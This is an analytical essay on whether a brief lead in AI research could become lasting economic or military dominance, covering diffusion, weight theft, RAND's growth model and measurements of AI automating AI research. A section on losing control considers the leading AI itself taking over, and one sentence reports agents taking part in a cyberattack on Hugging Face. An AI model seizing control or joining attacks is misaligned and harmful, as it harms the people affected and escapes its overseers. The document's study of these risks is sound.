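In his 2019 post, Kokotajlo predicted that leaks and successful spying would become only slightly more frequent even if research became 100 times faster, because the people, companies and governments involved would be much like today's. Suppose a rival needs six months to learn about a discovery and reproduce it, so its ideas are six months behind the leader's. If the leader's research becomes ten times faster and the delay is still six months, the rival will be behind by the equivalent of five years of research at the original pace.

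Kokotajlo later used this argument against Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, who had suggested that diffusion might stop one country from outgrowing the rest of the world. Kokotajlo argued that engineers would need about as long as they do today to reverse-engineer a new product, however quickly an AI had designed it, and that the product would probably be obsolete by the time they could make it. He also expected fewer leaks, because hardly anyone would know the secrets of a laboratory in which AI did the work, and foreign governments would have few employees to bribe or recruit.

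Davidson replied that followers would have AI too. If AI speeds up design, it should speed up copying at least as much, since the copier starts with a finished example. Kokotajlo accepted this for countries with equally good AI, but argued that a follower six months behind in a fast takeoff would have much weaker AI. It would copy faster than people can, but more slowly than the leader invents. Davidson agreed that this was plausible while the explosion lasted, but expected followers to obtain almost equally good AI once it ended.

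This argument applies poorly to stolen weights. Ideas tend to leak one at a time, but a thief who copies a model's weights gets the results of all the research behind it at once. If capability doubles every month and the thief obtains a two-week-old copy, a 64-fold gap shrinks to about 1.4-fold. A theft just before the takeoff would be worth even more, because the thief could begin its own takeoff at about the same time as the leader.

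But a thief with few chips would soon fall behind again. If research speed depended entirely on computing power, a thief with a sixteenth of the leader's chips would need 64 months for a doubling that takes the leader four months.

AI may also make spying faster, by searching a network for weaknesses or sorting through stolen files in minutes. The leader would have better AI for its defence, but it would have to protect every copy of its weights, because a thief needs only one. Kokotajlo wrote in 2019 that AI might make leaks easier or harder, and that he was not especially confident which. His argument is stronger for know-how, which passes between people, than for files.

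A leader can also stop followers from distilling its best models by keeping them for its own use, and this matters more as research speeds up. If the leader releases each model six months late while capability doubles every month, followers can distil only a system 64 times less capable than the leader's best. Delaying release would also be more attractive than it is now, because the leader could use the unreleased model to help develop its successor.

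But a company that doesn't sell its best models gives up income it could spend on chips. Kokotajlo thought investors, a parent company or a government might pay for about five years of secrecy, and pointed out that Google's parent company had covered DeepMind's losses for years. Meanwhile, a close competitor that kept selling its models could spend the income on more computing power. Secrecy is therefore easier for a government-funded project than for a company in a commercial race.

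### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson explores whether the leader could win without attacking anyone, by growing until it makes up almost all of the world economy. Countries have mostly grown exponentially, so a country with eight times its neighbour's output will still have eight times as much if both grow at the same rate. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output, and growth may keep accelerating.

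Suppose one country's economy is 50% larger than another's. At today's growth rate of about 3% a year, the larger economy is 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead. But when output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the larger economy is 128 times the size of the smaller one. The same arithmetic applies to research, with capability in place of output.

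Davidson then considers trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow alone, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it, so it would need to start with more than half of world output. He thinks AI might raise its share that far. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise in US output relative to the rest of the world's would give the United States a share of about 72%. A group of countries could also reach the threshold by cooperating, and the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

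Breaking off trade would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. The United States could not quickly replace the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, for example. But if the US economy were doubling at least once a year, it would soon recover the lost output, and the country might accept that loss in exchange for lasting dominance.

Davidson considers diffusion a more serious obstacle. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories, raw materials and workers are. If an AI instructed German workers to build better robots in a German factory, for example, others could study the robots there and the German government could tax the profits. To prevent this, the United States would have to forbid sales that made its own companies richer. Davidson thinks the country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated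 effort to prevent diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is a group of allies that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Such a group might also worry about the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the remaining 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson doesn't think this risk would necessarily stop anyone, but it gives allies a reason to be careful about whom they help get ahead.

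### RAND's model of economic dominance

Davidson left open whether diffusion or the leader's growth would prove stronger. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, modelled both in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). His model has a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc of countries, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (T), how widely they use it (D), their hardware (H) and their income (Y). The leader begins with a temporary head start. After that has faded, the gaps change each year by these amounts:

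- Technology: aT + bD
- Deployment: cT − dD
- Hardware: mY − eH

A bloc that uses AI widely learns how to improve it (b), and better AI is put to more uses (c). A richer bloc buys more hardware (m). The follower gradually catches up in deployment (d) and hardware (e). If the leader's deployment exceeds what its hardware can run, another term holds deployment back, and the leader learns only from the AI it can run.

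Diffusion pushes the number a below zero, while AI that improves AI pushes it above zero. The model measures gaps as logarithms of ratios, so when a gap halves, a leader that was four times as good becomes only twice as good. If a is −0.14 and nothing else affects technology, the gap halves in about five years. If a is 0.5, the gap doubles every 1.4 years, so a leader that is twice as good becomes four times as good after 1.4 years and 16 times as good after another 1.4.

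A lead can reinforce itself even if a is negative. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if b times c is greater than d times the absolute value of a. For example, if a is −0.14 and d is 0.2, values of 0.2 for both b and c are enough. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. If hardware is scarce, the leader can get a similar effect by spending its higher income on chips and data centres and learning from the additional AI they run.

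Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half. He counted how often the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year.

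| Length of the head start | 100-fold income gap, fast investment | 100-fold income gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% of runs | 39% of runs |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

About half of all runs produced a 100-fold gap. In roughly another fifth, catch-up forces were stronger and the lead faded. The remaining runs also favoured the leader, but so weakly that it was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

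The length of the head start made little difference. With fast investment, making it eight times as long raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62% and hardly changed the share in which the lead faded. In this model, whether a lead lasts depends on the strength of the feedback, and a longer head start mainly brings dominance sooner. If the model is right about this, we can't infer much about whether today's leads will last from how short they are.

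But the results do not mean that a real lead has an even chance of becoming permanent, because Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made self-improvement stronger than diffusion in about 62.5% of the runs. About 78% of those runs produced a 100-fold gap, and they account for 1,942 of the 2,024 such gaps. The other 82 came from the remaining 1,500 or so runs, a rate of about 5%. Reinvesting income in hardware produced 80 of them, and the development flywheel produced two. The model therefore strongly supports the claim that a lead will last if AI improves itself faster than its secrets spread, but it provides no evidence that AI will do so.

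The upper limit for *a* is also uncertain. Sytsma based it on an estimate that automated research could make software progress three to six times as fast, and used a value of four. He then assumed, for simplicity, that half of software progress matters and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader despite diffusion. If the leader kept only an eighth, the limit would halve. The calculation also gives a constant speed at which the leader would pull away, but the model multiplies that figure by the size of the gap, so the leader pulls away faster and faster.

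The model assumes that diffusion is equally strong however far behind the follower is. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would eventually stop growing, although it might still be very large.

Even with self-improving AI, the leader takes years to become dominant. In his own summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about ten years to a 100-fold economic gap with self-improving AI, and 14.5 years without it. He also tested strong measures by the follower to restrict the leader's chips, research and investment once the leader was five times as rich. These prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI but in only 12% of the cases with it, and they worked better if the follower acted earlier. The model does not include sabotage or war, but a government that believed its results would have a reason to strike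 before it could be sure that the leader's advantage would last.

### Experiments need chips

Automated researchers and their experiments would both run on chips. Suppose AI did all the thinking and programming instantly but could not shorten the experiments. Research would then become at most twice as fast if experiments had taken up half of the original research time, and at most five times as fast if they had taken up a fifth.

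Such a bottleneck rules out runaway growth, but the leader can still be far ahead. If capability doubles every four months before the speed-up, a six-month lead makes the leader 2.8 times as capable. The same lead makes it eight times as capable if research becomes twice as fast, and about 180 times as capable if research becomes five times as fast.

A shortage of chips also affects who stays ahead. Kokotajlo considered a case in which Israel had a six-month lead but only 5% of the world's computing power, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He concluded that the United States would catch up quickly. The United States leads China and also has far more chips, so a shortage would make it harder for China to catch up. The leading American companies have similar resources, so none of them could rely on this advantage against the others.

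### Ideas that become harder to find

In the example where successive doublings take four, two and one months, every doubling requires the same amount of research, and the AI that does it becomes twice as fast each time. But in most fields, ideas become harder to find. If each doubling requires twice as much research as the last, every doubling takes four months. If each requires three times as much, they take four, six and nine months, and progress slows.

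Milder diminishing returns would delay an explosion without preventing it. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, successive doublings take 4, 3 and 2.25 months, and the series reaches its limit after 16 months instead of eight. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns to slow self-improving AI, but whether they prevent an explosion depends on how steep they are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows for self-improvement that produces important gains without explosive growth.

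Diminishing returns help the follower most at the end of a takeoff, when the leader slows down as it nears the limit and the follower is still growing at its fastest. Unless the leader has acted in the meantime, the gap closes about as quickly as it opened.

### Factories, armies and sabotage

What a leader can achieve before then depends partly on how fast it can build. Davidson estimates that robots and factories would double about once a year shortly after AGI. If two countries had equal industries and one began this growth six months earlier, it would have 1.4 times as many factories as the other, or 64 times as many if factories doubled every month. A software takeoff therefore brings lasting economic dominance only if industry also expands very fast, either at the same time or soon after.

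Overtaking the rest of the world is especially difficult for a company. Davidson imagines one with $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before its rivals obtain equally good AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company would have to double its capital almost every month to overtake it, which Davidson thought unlikely. He later found it somewhat more plausible, because the AI available at the end of a software explosion would be much more capable than the first AGI.

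The 100-fold gap in RAND's model is in income, and Sytsma leaves open whether it would bring military or political dominance. Fearon's example of North Korea shows that even an enormous economy does not guarantee control over a country with nuclear weapons.

Sabotage might take much less time than building an industry. Kokotajlo expects a leader that foresees a rival catching up in six months to spend those months stopping it, by hacking, political manoeuvres or new weapons. For example, a company might persuade its government to combine all American computing power in one national project, then arrange for its own staff and AI to run it. The leader would then keep its lead by sabotaging its rivals, and growth would matter only because it made the sabotage possible.

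This is the most plausible way for a short lead to last, because it requires neither endless acceleration nor an industry that doubles every month. The leader would, however, have to suppress its rivals without provoking a war too damaging to be worth the lead. Fearon's reasons for thinking that nuclear forces would survive an attack by superior AI do not apply to a rival's data centres, but those forces could still deter a state from attacking the data centres. A company's domestic competitors have no such deterrent and would depend on courts and the government for protection.

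### A leader that loses control

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the danger of losing control of AI, which makes a lasting lead less valuable but doesn't narrow the gap. Sytsma assumes that AI does what its operators intend, and says that his results depend on this. Kokotajlo worried less about a country or company taking over the world than that the leading project's own AI might do so, in which case those in the lead would lose along with everyone else.

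Faster progress makes this more likely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that self-improvement may accelerate AI's capabilities more than it accelerates safety research, discussion within the company or society's ability to respond. If AI advances as much in a month as it now does in a year, a system that takes a month to test for safety will be the equivalent of a year out of date when the test ends. AI could do some of the safety work, but people would have to trust it before they had finished checking it.

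Aschenbrenner wants a lead long enough to spend part of it on safety. If capability doubles every month, a six-month lead is a 64-fold gap in capability. If the leader pauses for three months and the follower does not slow down, the gap shrinks to eightfold, and a six-month pause eliminates it. The faster the takeoff, the more capability the leader gives up with each month it spends on safety.

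## Measurements of whether AI is speeding up AI research

In RAND's growth model, a lead, however short, usually lasted if AI improved itself faster than its secrets spread. Most of the data on how much AI speeds up AI research come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both report large gains in particular kinds of work, but there is much less evidence that AI progress as a whole has sped up.

### Code, experiments and judgement

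Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic launched its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

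In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, has found that it is hard to get accurate answers to similar surveys. It cites this research in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic report.

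Timed tests don't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic tests each model it releases by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The results show that Claude has overtaken people at this kind of task, but Anthropic can't necessarily train its real models 52 times as fast, because the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code is.

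Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in a research session. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51%. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful to a researcher who is stuck, but if it made every decision, it would often replace a good one with a worse one.

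OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that by mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that the company's research staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this measures the work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. Agents did very little high-level planning. Their success rate on tasks researchers gave them rose between January and July, but when they completed a task that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had usually stepped in at least once.

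The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI also reached a record in August. The company's computing power had grown significantly, so some of this increase would probably have happened without agents.

### Why more automation need not mean faster progress

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means level 4, where Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work had reached level 5.

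A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels, so the levels come from the model being assessed. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which might let them check the levels.

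Even if the grades are correct, they could make the change look larger than it is. By August, over 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, and at level 3 Claude already does large parts of a task under close direction. A task can move up to level 4 when a person directs Claude less closely, which may save little time.

The index also does not measure speed. If the work that Claude leads had taken 26% of research time, and Claude reduced that to zero, research would become only 1.35 times as fast. Claude may also save time on level 3 work, so the real gain could be larger.

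Code review can be a bottleneck, as experiments can. At Anthropic, people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. That could be true even if individual researchers did their own work four times as fast. If that work originally took 60% of the time needed for an advance, and waiting for experiments took the other 40%, the advance would arrive only about 1.8 times as fast.

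Some of the extra work is also less valuable than what people did before. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so Claude did not save the company four years of labour.

METR warns that AI could speed up research substantially before it can do all of the work, so a low level of automation does not rule out rapid progress either.

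### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

AI progress can keep accelerating on its own only if better AI speeds up research faster than new ideas become harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the strength of this feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asking whether AI progress would keep accelerating if a company added no more people or chips.

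The loop has three steps:

1. Better algorithms make AI more capable. A 1% gain in *algorithmic efficiency*, the capability a company gets from a given amount of training compute, adds about 0.065 points on Epoch AI's index.
2. More capable AI makes research more productive, by an unknown percentage for each point.
3. More productive research improves the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1% increase in research effort eventually yields a 1% gain in efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year.

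The loop sustains itself if an initial gain of 1% leads to a further gain of more than 1%. This requires each additional point on the index to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how much each point has actually raised productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers, and one influential study found that it made them less productive. If productivity has since quadrupled, as Anthropic's staff thought, each point added about 9%. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen about ninefold.

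Anthropic stated in August that research had become no more than twice as fast. If so, the gain is at most about 4.4% a point. But an average over 16 points may not show a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

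The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold growth when all stages of training are counted. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, and a gain of 9% a point would be enough. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI programming grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithmic progress does not keep pace, each unit of effort yields less, which raises the threshold.

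It is therefore reasonable to think the loop is still too weak, particularly if research is less than twice as fast, but better data could change that conclusion. Crossing the threshold might also speed up progress only temporarily. If AI can improve just one part of the training process, and that part already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that part's efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to start in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Much of hacking is also easy to check, because an attack either works or fails. A leader could therefore gain a military advantage from self-improving AI well before it gained much economic advantage.

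### Has progress itself become faster?

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen fairly steadily, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024. During most of that period, Anthropic was moving from code written by people to code written by Claude. If this change had greatly accelerated AI progress, scores should have started to rise faster.

Growth in computing power and algorithms is enough to explain the increase. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train models grows four- to fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency triples. They convert this growth into an expected gain of 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the actual rise. The comparison is rough because there is little data on training since 2024.

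AI could be contributing to progress even if the index rises steadily. If good ideas are becoming harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI's help. The index also includes a model only after its release, so it would miss a recent acceleration inside a company.

Anthropic argues that progress has sped up, citing METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete. The length of these tasks, measured by the time a human would need, used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. AI-assisted research is only one possible cause of this speedup. American companies have also greatly increased the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, which may be particularly useful for long tasks.

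### What the length of the lead can reveal

If AI speeds up research only for the leader, the lead should grow. A seven-month lead should grow, for example, if AI makes only the leader's progress 1.5 times as fast. If followers get equally useful research tools, the lead may stay the same or even shrink.

| Who speeds up | Lead after one year | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 8.7 months | 12.7 months |
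| Both, but the follower seven months later | 7 months | 7 months |
| Both at the same time | 4.7 months | 4.7 months |

In the last case, the lead shrinks as in Kokotajlo's correction, because a faster follower makes the same progress in less time. AI could therefore be speeding up research even if the lead stays at seven months, as long as followers get the same help from AI seven months later.

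If only the leader speeds up, the lead grows slowly at first. After a year, the leader has made extra progress equal to six months at the old pace, but the lead has grown by less than two months. Much of the extra progress does not add to the lead until the follower has to match it.

Followers can use some of the same tools for their own AI research, such as open-weight models or Claude, which Anthropic says Alibaba has used this way. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were about eight points behind the best closed ones. If a 16-point gain quadruples research productivity, and each point multiplies productivity by the same factor, a leader with the best closed model would be twice as productive as a follower limited to open ones. If a 16-point gain only doubles productivity, the leader would be about 1.4 times as productive.

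Companies may widen this difference deliberately. *The Gentle Singularity; the Fast Takeoff* quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who expects AI companies to hold back some research abilities from their competitors.

A longer American lead over China would not by itself show that AI was speeding up American research, because tighter chip controls and defences against distillation would also lengthen it. IFP's estimate of 13 months without distillation is nearly the same as the 12.7 months in the table. The lead also may not grow even if AI tools are speeding up research, because the leader may slow down for other reasons. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after its agents took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

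To separate these causes, researchers would have to measure how fast the leader is progressing. Chip controls and distillation defences hold followers back but do not make the leader faster. If AI is responsible, the leader should be getting more progress from the same people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the figures needed to check this, including how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

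American companies all have access to advanced chips, so if one of them had a powerful research tool that the others lacked, it should pull away from them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found no such gap in March 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The best models of the top four companies were within 25 points of each other, so voters would prefer the first to the fourth at most 54% of the time. Meanwhile, the best closed model's lead over the best open one had grown from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%.

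This pattern could arise if the leading companies all benefited from similar research tools and open developers benefited less, but it could equally arise if open developers had fewer chips. The figures also date from only a month after Claude was leading less than 1% of Anthropic's research, so they don't measure how the growth in automation since then has affected the gaps.
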